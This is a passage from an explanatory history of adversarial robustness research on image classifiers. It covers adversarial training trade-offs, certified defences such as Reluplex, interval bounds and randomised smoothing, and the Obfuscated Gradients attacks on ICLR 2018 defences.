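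Gowal and colleagues improved on PGD by aiming each restart at a different wrong class. They illustrate the advantage with a one-dimensional, three-class example in which only one wrong class is reachable within the budget. PGD moves towards whichever wrong class scores higher at its starting point. If half the starting points lead towards the unreachable class, two PGD restarts succeed 75% of the time, while aiming one restart at each wrong class always succeeds.

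Nearly four years of white-box attacks lowered the MNIST figure by 1.6 points, and more than two years of them lowered the CIFAR-10 figure by 3 points. This fits the conjecture that PGD is close to the strongest possible gradient attack. An independent test in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also failed to break the defence. The leaderboards are a poor guide to how many people tried, because MadryLab generally listed only entries that beat the current record. However, it extended the first MNIST deadline, citing increased interest.

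### What it cost

A PGD attack with seven steps needs seven gradient computations, and the parameter update needs one more, so training on CIFAR-10 this way takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training of the same network. The 40-step attack used for MNIST takes about 41 times as much. The wider network requires still more computation.

PGD training also more than doubled the wide CIFAR-10 network's error rate on unaltered images.

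The defence protected mostly against the kind of perturbation used in training. Accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply once the ℓ∞ budget slightly exceeded 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked the MNIST network with perturbations limited by the sum of all the changes, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels a lot. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* cites their work as evidence that ℓ∞ training gives only limited robustness under other measures. Such attacks fall outside the original claim, which covered only changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. A later benchmark, MultiRobustBench, tests CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of change, including elastic distortion and recolouring.

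### Does robustness have to reduce accuracy?

Each of these drawbacks became a research question. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured how much clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as the perturbations allowed in training grew larger. Ordinary training gave 92.20% clean accuracy.

| ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy after PGD training | Robust accuracy after PGD training |
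|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Mixing unaltered images into every batch recovered some clean accuracy but reduced robustness. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, accuracy was 84.72% on clean images and 37.56% on adversarial ones.

They also proved that the conflict can be unavoidable. In one example, the data has two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature has the same sign as the class 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features are weak, each equal to 0.03 times the class plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has noise of only 0.01, so it predicts the class about 99.9% of the time.

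An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 reverses their average, and a classifier that relies on it is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so one with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. This conflict is a property of the task, so more data doesn't help.

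This is a constructed problem, and Tsipras and colleagues did not prove that photographs behave the same way. They explained why the 2013 and 2014 papers had reported the opposite effect, that adversarial training improved accuracy on MNIST. When data is limited or the task is easy, adversarial examples act as useful extra training data, and the benefit disappears as the dataset grows.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a related pattern among 18 ImageNet models. Its fitted curve implies that raising accuracy from 60% to 80% cuts the ℓ∞ change needed to fool a model by about two-thirds.

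Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, looked for a way to control the trade-off. They split robust error into ordinary mistakes and correct answers that an attacker can change because the input is close to the decision boundary. To show how far the two can conflict, they divided a line into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. The perfect classifier makes no ordinary mistakes, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an ordinary error of 50% and a robust error of 50%.

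Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

loss(θ, x, y) + β × max over δ in Δ of D(F(x + δ), F(x)),

where F gives the network's probabilities and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the second penalises any perturbation that changes the network's answer, right or wrong. Raising β favours robustness over accuracy.

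TRADES raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 57%, from about 47% for the best earlier defence that Zhang and colleagues considered. It also came first among roughly 2,000 submissions to the NeurIPS 2018 contest described in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), which tested new defences against new attacks. An attack by Gowal and colleagues later lowered the TRADES network's robust accuracy to 53.07%, about 9 points above that of the original PGD-trained network under the same attack.

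Adversarial training can also leave some classes of image with much lower accuracy and robustness than others, according to work described in the survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022).

### The need for more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) offered a less pessimistic explanation for low robust accuracy, which is that robust models may need more training data. It studied two classes of points, each class scattered randomly around its own centre, in a setting where a single training example is enough to classify new points well. Robust classification in the same setting needs many more examples, and their number grows at least in proportion to √d, where d is the number of dimensions of each input, as *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) summarises the result.

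A calculation with d = 10,000 shows why. Suppose every coordinate of one class's centre is +1 or −1, the other class's centre has the opposite signs, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 5. If a classifier uses one training example as its weights, a new point of the same class scores about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is nearly always right. But most of each weight is noise, and an attacker can use that noise as well as the signal to lower the score. By changing each coordinate by up to ε = 0.5, the attacker can lower the score by about 20,000. Averaging 100 training examples cuts the noise in the weights from 5 to 0.5. The average score is still about 10,000, but the attacker can now lower it by only about 5,000.

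In this setting a classifier can be both accurate and robust if it has enough training data, whereas in Tsipras and colleagues' example no amount of data makes both possible.

Labelled images are expensive, so researchers turned to unlabelled ones. They used an ordinary network to label the extra images, then ran adversarial training on these and the originals together. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combined this approach with TRADES. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) reached 57.20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra images and 65.88% with them. The amount of training data was evidently one limit on robustness, and several later entries on RobustBench used 20 million or more synthetic images.

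### Cheaper training, and when to stop

Many groups could not use adversarial training on large datasets because of the extra computation. Tsipras and colleagues, for example, used a reduced version of ImageNet with a few broad classes such as "dog" and "bird". In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), Shafahi and colleagues saved computation by getting the gradients for the parameters and the image from the same pass through the network. Their method updates both at once and repeats each batch several times.

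Wong, Rice and Kolter cut training time further in *Fast is better than free* (2020) by returning to FGSM, but starting it from a random point within the budget. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy against PGD in 6 minutes, compared with 10 hours for the free method. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, they reached 43% in 12 hours, while the free method took 50.

Tramèr and colleagues had already tried adding a random step to FGSM training, but their network failed against a 20-step attack. Wong and colleagues used a wider random start and a carefully chosen step size. Even so, training could collapse suddenly, with accuracy against PGD falling to almost zero while accuracy against FGSM stayed high, so they watched for this and stopped training early.

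*Initializing Perturbations in Multiple Directions for Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) compared the methods on CIFAR-10, running PGD training for 40 passes through the data, the free method for 96 and the fast method for 30. If PGD takes seven steps, it needs about 320 gradient computations per image, compared with 96 for the free method and 60 for the fast one. The free method had the highest robust accuracy of the methods compared, so reducing computation did not have to reduce robustness.

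In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter reported a different problem. Training an ordinary network for longer usually improves its accuracy on test images, or at least doesn't reduce it. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaked and then fell while robust accuracy on training images kept rising, an effect they called robust overfitting. Stopping PGD training near the peak matched the gains of almost all the more elaborate methods published since 2017, including TRADES. Some of the apparent progress from 47% to 57% may therefore have come from stopping training at a better time.

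### What the follow-up papers give as their reasons

Most of these papers open with the vulnerability of deep networks to small perturbations. Zhang and colleagues cite the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, and the proposal for the NeurIPS contest starts by calling vision algorithms "extremely susceptible" to such changes. Tsipras and colleagues also begin with this vulnerability, but then note that many defences had proved ineffective and that progress was recent. They ask whether robustness has any drawbacks beyond the extra computation and data it requires, and whether a robust model would be preferable if those were supplied.

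That question would have made little sense in 2016, when there was no robust model to compare with an ordinary one. Nor would it have made sense to ask how to reduce the compute adversarial training needs or when best to stop it. Researchers could point to the failure to explain why robustness matters, and the partial success gave them a specific problem to work on and a baseline to beat.

An introduction is weak evidence of why someone entered a field, since authors often cite the best-known result first out of habit. Tsipras, Schmidt and Mądry were also not newcomers. They had all worked on the 2017 defence, so their later papers show that its creators kept working on it. The NeurIPS contest is better evidence of wider interest, but its 2,000 submissions could have come from far fewer people, and its organisers invited attacks as well as defences.

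## Certified bounds, from 2017

PGD training held up well, but nobody could prove that it would withstand stronger attacks. A certificate proves this for a single image and a given perturbation budget. From 2017, researchers found several ways to produce certificates for neural networks.

### Bounds from both sides

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation within the chosen budget changes the classification. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that this is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound. An image without a certificate may be vulnerable, or the method may be too crude to find a proof.

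In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) trained an MNIST network for certification. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, PGD raised its error rate to 4.11%, and their method proved the network robust on all but 5.82% of the test images. The highest error rate that any attack within this budget could cause on the test set is therefore between 4.11% and 5.82%. For an ordinary network, PGD raised the error rate to 81.68%, and the same method could not certify any of the images.

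The gap between the bounds can contain real attacks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a small network that seemed robust on an image of a handwritten 8. PGD ran for 200 steps from each of 10 starting points without changing the predicted label. An exhaustive search within the same perturbation budget found a version that the network classified as a 2.

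### Exact verification

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed an exact method for checking whether any allowed input to a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) gives a forbidden output. Each ReLU is either active and passes its input on unchanged, or inactive and gives zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a standard solver can do the check quickly. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every network.

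Reluplex is designed to avoid most of these combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, by treating the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables that may temporarily be mismatched. The algorithm repairs these mismatches one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each variable can take, which often shows that a ReLU can only be in one state. In many runs, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was enough to resolve the rest.

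Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. The system's 45 networks, with 300 ReLUs each, took up less than 3 MB and could replace a lookup table of over 2 GB. One requirement was that a network never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks, in an average of 11 minutes each. Reluplex took 11 hours to find a violation of another requirement and ran out of time on a third. It also proved that small perturbations could not change the networks' advice for certain inputs.

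Reluplex answered each of eight simpler questions in at most 93 seconds. None of five general-purpose solvers answered more than three of them within a four-hour limit. These networks had only five inputs, however, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit.

### Interval bounds and convex relaxations

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to calculate a range that is sure to contain every possible output. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ is 0.5, x₂ is 0.2 and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest difference is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and the largest is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged and the output lies between 0.1 and 0.5.

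Interval bound propagation repeats this calculation layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the image is certified.

The ranges can be much too wide. Suppose a second neuron outputs x₁, and the network's final score is the second neuron's output minus the first's. That score is x₁ − (x₁ − x₂), which equals x₂, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent and gives a range from 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 to 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If a negative score meant a different class, the method would fail to certify a safe input.

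Wong and Kolter's method keeps the equations that connect the neurons, and approximates only the ReLUs that could be in either state. If a ReLU's input v can be anywhere from a negative value l to a positive value u, they allow any output z that satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and z ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

These conditions describe a triangle that contains the true outputs and some impossible ones. With l = −0.2 and u = 0.8, an input of 0 gives an output of 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.16. This is called a convex relaxation, because it replaces the set of possible outputs with a larger, convex one. Finding the worst case in the larger set is a linear program. If nothing in that set changes the label, no real perturbation can change it.

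Solving a linear program for every image and every wrong class would be too slow for training. Wong and Kolter instead used duality, in which any valid solution to a related problem gives a guaranteed bound on the original one. They calculated such a solution with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network, then trained the classifier to improve the bound.

This raised the error rate on unaltered MNIST digits from 1.07% to 1.80%. Training took about five hours on one graphics card, 100 to 1,000 times as long as usual. Calculating the ranges for each ReLU required at least one pass through the network for every input value, which Wong and Kolter called "completely infeasible" for ImageNet.

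Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) worked on the problem at the same time, in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*. They bounded the size of the gradient across all the images within the attack budget, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image. Calculating that bound exactly resembles MAXCUT, an NP-hard problem about dividing a graph in two, so they adapted an approximation to MAXCUT called a semidefinite relaxation. Their network had one hidden layer, and they proved that no attack with a budget of 0.1 could raise its MNIST error rate above 35%. Wong and Kolter said their own figure was much lower because they could use deeper, convolutional networks.

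Gowal and colleagues then showed that the crudest method could work best if the network learned to suit it. Interval bounds cost only about as much as two ordinary passes through a network. They trained networks on the worst-case scores from these bounds, raising the budget gradually from zero, and the networks adapted until the bounds became tight. They measured the results with an exact solver, counting an image as a failure if neither the solver nor a simpler relaxation could certify it:

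| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Best earlier certified accuracy | Certified accuracy after interval training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.33% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 80.68% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 21.78% | 32.04% |

On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the guaranteed accuracy is higher than the 88% that Mądry and colleagues' network kept after four years of public attacks. On CIFAR-10, it is well below the 44% that their network kept. Gowal and colleagues also certified 6% of ImageNet pictures, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing, but they shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels and allowed changes of only 1/255 per pixel.

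The need for special training was a limitation. In a second paper, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang observed that relaxations gave loose bounds on networks not trained with them. Their tighter relaxation gave useful guarantees for three networks trained in other ways.

### Randomised smoothing

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) avoided analysing the network's internal structure by borrowing a method from research on protecting personal data. The method, differential privacy, adds random noise to a computation on a database so that changing one person's record has little effect on the probability of any result. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. They added noise inside the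 network and averaged its scores over many runs.

An image is certified if the average score of the top class is far enough above the others. In the simplest case, the condition is

top score > e^(2a) × second-highest score,

where a smaller a means a stronger privacy guarantee. With a = 0.5, the top score must be about 2.7 times the second. Scores of 0.7 and 0.2 would pass, while 0.6 and 0.3 would not. This was the first certified defence to work at the scale of ImageNet, but its guarantees were much weaker than the noise could support.

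Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the strongest possible guarantee for Gaussian noise. Their method takes any classifier, shows it many noisy copies of an image, and returns the class it chooses most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the classifier chooses the winning class with probability p, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

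radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a normal variable falls with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 0.64. An attacker with that budget could change 1,000 values in the image by about 5 levels each on the scale of 0 to 255.

The proof uses the worst classifier consistent with p, whose decision boundary is a flat surface directly across the attacker's path. When p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, that boundary is 0.64 from the image. Moving the image 0.32 towards it reduces the winning class's share of the noisy copies from 90% to about 74%, and moving it 0.64 reduces the share to 50%. A real network may be more robust than this, but p alone is not enough to prove it.

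Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies. This sample size limits the radius they can certify, even if the classifier chooses the same class every time. If p were 0.99993, 100,000 identical answers would still happen about once in 1,000 tries, since 0.99993^100,000 ≈ 0.001. So the most they can claim with 99.9% confidence is that p is at least about 0.99993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.8, the largest radius they can certify is about 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise that limit only to about 4.3σ.

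More noise raises the cap but makes the image harder to recognise. Even though Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures was only 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1. Certified accuracy was 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for a prediction without a certificate. Each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

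Smoothing could nevertheless use a full-sized network, which no other certified defence could do on ImageNet at the time. According to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units, and even networks below that size had to be trained in ways that limited what they could learn.

### The diffusion denoiser and later results

Better image generators led to better smoothing. A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from pictures and can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used an existing diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before passing it to an existing classifier. They did not have to retrain either model for ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee still applied, because it holds for any classifier used inside the procedure.

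Cleaning each copy in one step was more accurate than the gradual process used to generate pictures, and hundreds of times cheaper. The whole method took under 15 lines of code. It compares with earlier smoothing methods on ImageNet as follows:

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best other method before the denoiser | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.0% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37.0% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
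| 1.5 | 29.0% | 39.8% | 38.1% |
| 2.0 | 19.0% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12.0% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

Lecuyer and colleagues' method had reached 16% at a radius of 0.5. The denoiser beat the previous best at that radius by 14 points, but it did worse than older methods at the largest radii. Unlike the older methods, it also used models trained on extra data, so the denoising may not explain the whole gain.

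Researchers have since struggled to improve on these figures for ImageNet. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at a radius of 1.5, the best in its comparison but below the 38.1% from 2022. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), diffusion-based methods still did better than the new method, though the new method was 9 to 12 times faster.

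On smaller images, many of the recent gains came from limiting a network's Lipschitz constant, the most it can magnify a change in its input. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested this in 2013. If the gap between the top two scores is 0.6 and can shrink by at most 2 for each unit of ℓ2 distance, no change smaller than 0.3 can alter the label. With a constant of 800,000, roughly the bound that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet, the certified radius would be less than a millionth. Researchers therefore design the layers to keep the constant small.

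A network of this kind in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) classified 81.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 70.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 42.5% at 108/255. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled the approach to billions of parameters and beat earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and two similar datasets at every radius except 108/255 on CIFAR-10, where a network from 2022 still had the highest certified accuracy, 49.0%.

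Progress on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has been slow. The 2025 comparison listed a certified accuracy of 35.3% for the best interval-based methods, only about 3 percentage points above Gowal and colleagues' result from 2018. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that Lipschitz-based networks lead at this budget. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) raised the best certified accuracy for ordinary ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet by an average of 0.37 percentage points.

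### What a certificate is worth

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security". A certificate gives a distance within which the model's answer stays the same, but it does not show that the answer is right, so an adversarial example can have a certificate too. A classifier that gave every input the same label with 75% confidence could certify all of them.

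Researchers can ignore this problem when they calculate certified accuracy, because they know the correct labels and count only correct answers, but a deployed system doesn't have those labels. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates help attackers by showing them where not to search, so only trusted users should see the certificates.

Wong and Kolter anticipated part of this objection in 2017. Suppose an attacker changes a correctly classified image by less than ε, and the altered image has a certificate with radius ε. Every input within ε of the altered image, including the original, then gets the same label. The altered image is therefore classified correctly, and the attack fails. A system that rejects every input without a certificate would catch all successful attacks smaller than ε, though it would also reject some harmless inputs.

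The certified adversarial examples that worry Cullen and colleagues must therefore lie outside the certified radius or come from images that the model already got wrong. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds if the attacker is known to stay within the budget. The disagreement is mostly about whether real attackers would stay within it. Wong and Kolter didn't assume they would, and gave patterned glasses and simple rotations as examples of attacks that an ℓ∞ budget doesn't cover. Cohen and colleagues also point out that an attacker could alter images to make a smoothed classifier abstain from classifying them much of the time.

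Another objection to certification is the compute it requires, especially for smoothing. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with 100,000 noisy copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. It proposes training a second network to predict the result of the vote, then calibrating those predictions so that the radii hold with high probability. Lipschitz-based certificates take only milliseconds per image, according to Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

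Murray also found a flaw in these easier-to-compute certificates, which is that their proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. He produced counterexamples to certificates from a program that had been formally verified. An attacker who controlled the network's parameters could make the program issue false certificates for ordinary test images at standard perturbation budgets. His repair calculates how far rounding could move the outputs and allows for it in the certificate.

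### The researchers who worked on certification

Several of the early papers presented certification as a response to broken defences. Raghunathan and colleagues asked whether it could end the "arms race" between attackers and defenders. Wong and Kolter called the situation "untenable", noting that attackers had broken many of the defences at a recent conference before its reviewers had finished their work. Lecuyer and colleagues pointed out that distillation, an earlier defence, had been defeated. Katz and colleagues instead wanted to show that aircraft software was safe, and mentioned adversarial examples as evidence that networks can behave unexpectedly.

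The techniques came from established fields. Katz and colleagues extended the automated solvers used to check hardware and software, and presented the result, Reluplex, at Computer Aided Verification (CAV), a leading conference on formal verification. Wong and Kolter drew on robust optimisation, a set of methods for finding solutions that work even when some of the data is uncertain. Cohen and colleagues adapted their proof from a 1933 result by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson on the best way to test a hypothesis. The use of these techniques does not show that researchers from those fields joined in, since machine-learning researchers can use tools such as linear programming themselves.

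The yearly Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, is better evidence. It began in 2020, and one of its stated aims is to bring researchers together. Each problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a requirement for the outputs. A team's software must prove that the requirement always holds or find an input that violates it. In the 2026 contest, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. In the 2024 contest, teams had to choose their software's settings before seeing the final test problems (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*).

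In *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) counted 8 teams in 2020, 12 in 2021 and 11 in 2022. The problems became much harder over those years, and the largest networks in 2022 had 140 million parameters. In 2020 every team used ordinary processors, but by 2022 the top three had converged on using graphics cards and splitting hard problems into cases. α,β-CROWN, which won in both 2021 and 2022, calculates bounds like those of Wong and Kolter. When the bounds are too loose, it splits ReLUs into cases, as Reluplex does.

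α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, when Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reported 11 teams with 13 tools. The event took place alongside CAV, and the entrants included groups from Germany, France, Britain, Australia and India as well as the United States. The organisers also tightened their checks on counterexamples, because rounding could make two contradictory answers both appear correct.

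The competition therefore attracted a lasting community from formal verification, but the number of teams has hardly changed since 2021. That number is an imperfect measure of interest, because each team must support many kinds of network. Brix and colleagues saw a growing gap between the number of teams that registered and the number that submitted a tool, and suspected that the work was deterring some teams. Some entrants also take part for reasons other than adversarial examples. The problems have included database indexing and automatic control, and in 2026 they still included the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues had used to test Reluplex.

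## Defences that hid the gradient and were broken, 2018 to 2020

Certified defences worked only for small perturbations or small networks, so most people who proposed a defence still tested it by attacking it. By 2018 they usually used strong attacks that take many steps, as Carlini and Wagner had urged, and several new defences seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested whether these defences were as robust as they seemed.

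### Nine defences from one conference

To avoid accusations of picking easy targets, they selected every defence paper accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. This rule excluded "Ensemble Adversarial Training", which claimed only black-box robustness, and two certified defences, leaving nine papers.

| Defence | How it works | Dataset and budget | Accuracy left |
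|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags an input by its distances to nearby examples | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Rebuilds the image, for example from patches of clean pictures | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
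| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the closest one a generator can make | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on examples made for an earlier network | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 15% |
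| PGD adversarial training | Trains on many-step examples | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 47% |

The first seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking caused by a defence's design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of them completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partially.

The rows are not directly comparable because the datasets differ in difficulty and the ℓ2 figures are the root-mean-square change per pixel. The papers that introduced thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend also combined them with adversarial training, but the table gives the accuracy of each defence alone. The researchers who proposed local intrinsic dimensionality said they had not intended it as a defence, although they had argued that it was hard to evade as a detector.

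The last two defences kept the accuracy their creators had claimed. Cascade adversarial training had claimed only about 16%, while Mądry and colleagues' PGD training kept over 70% at the same budget. PGD training was therefore the only one of the nine to keep a substantial share of its accuracy without hiding the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* won a best paper award at ICML 2018, another leading conference, according to a blog summary of the paper.

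### Rounding and the backward pass

Some defences include a step with no useful derivative, which causes what Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call shattered gradients. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to one decimal place to try to erase small perturbations. Raising a pixel from 0.62 to 0.621 then has no effect, because both values round to 0.6. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the few values where the rounded result jumps.

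Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the input through each layer to get a score. The backward pass then works back from the score to the input, multiplying by the derivative of each layer. In a backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker keeps the rounding in the forward pass but treats it as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, in the backward pass. If g is the rounding and f is the classifier, the attacker uses

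∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

This is reasonable because a rounded value is close to the original. For example, take the earlier two-input model, which has a score of 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1.4 and chooses class A when the score is positive, and round both inputs first. The approximate gradient of the score is (4, −2), so the attacker lowers x₁ and raises x₂. With a budget of 0.08 and steps of 0.04, the attack goes as follows:

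| Stage | Input | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.62, 0.29) | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.4 |
| After step 1 | (0.58, 0.33) | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.4 |
| After step 2 | (0.54, 0.37) | (0.5, 0.4) | −0.2 |

The first step does not change the score, and following the true gradient would not have produced it. The second step moves both inputs past a rounding threshold, and the model outputs the wrong class.

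The attacker can also approximate a defence with a function other than the identity. Thermometer encoding with ten levels, for example, turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, and the attacker can replace its abrupt steps with gradual ramps on the backward pass. The forward pass must still use the real defence. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the approximation in both passes, their attack became many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend.

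Goodfellow and his colleagues designed thermometer encoding to break up the near-linear behaviour that he had blamed for adversarial examples. Under their own attack, a network with the encoding kept 50% accuracy, or 80% if it was also adversarially trained. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the network easier to fool. The combined network had trained against their weaker attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

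### Random defences and long computations

A randomised defence gives a different gradient each time, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call a stochastic gradient. If raising a pixel increases the loss by 3 units under half of the random settings and lowers it by 1 unit under the other half, a single sample gives the wrong direction half the time. The average effect is an increase of 1, so the attacker should raise the pixel. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye had helped to develop for the 3D-printed turtle, estimates this average:

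∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) × Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)),

where the tᵢ are k random samples of the defence's transformation.

The resizing defence scales a 299×299-pixel image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels square and places it at random in a 331×331 frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations. Its creators tested an attack on a small fixed set of these, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and called an attack on a much larger set "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT) needs only a fresh random sample at each step. It reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted only if it succeeded in all ten of ten random trials.

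The third type of obfuscated gradient, called vanishing or exploding gradients, arises when a defence runs a long computation before classifying the image. Defense-GAN, for example, takes many steps of gradient descent to find the closest image that its generator can produce. The backward pass multiplies the derivatives of all those steps. If each of 200 steps multiplied the gradient by 0.9, it would shrink to less than a billionth of its original size, and if each multiplied it by 1.1, it would grow to about 190 million times its original size.

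An attacker can avoid the long computation by changing the variable. Let G(z) be the image that the generator makes from a list of numbers z. Instead of changing the image x directly, the attacker solves

min over z of ‖G(z) − x‖² + c × penalty(G(z)),

where the penalty falls as the classifier gets closer to making a mistake. The result is already an image that the generator can produce, so a perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave it unchanged. This attack always succeeded against such an ideal version, with an average distortion only 1.46 times that needed for an undefended classifier. The real Defense-GAN searches imperfectly and often moves the image away from the adversarial example. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner therefore used BPDA against it, which succeeded 45% of the time and left the 55% in the table.

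### A mistake in one of the attacks

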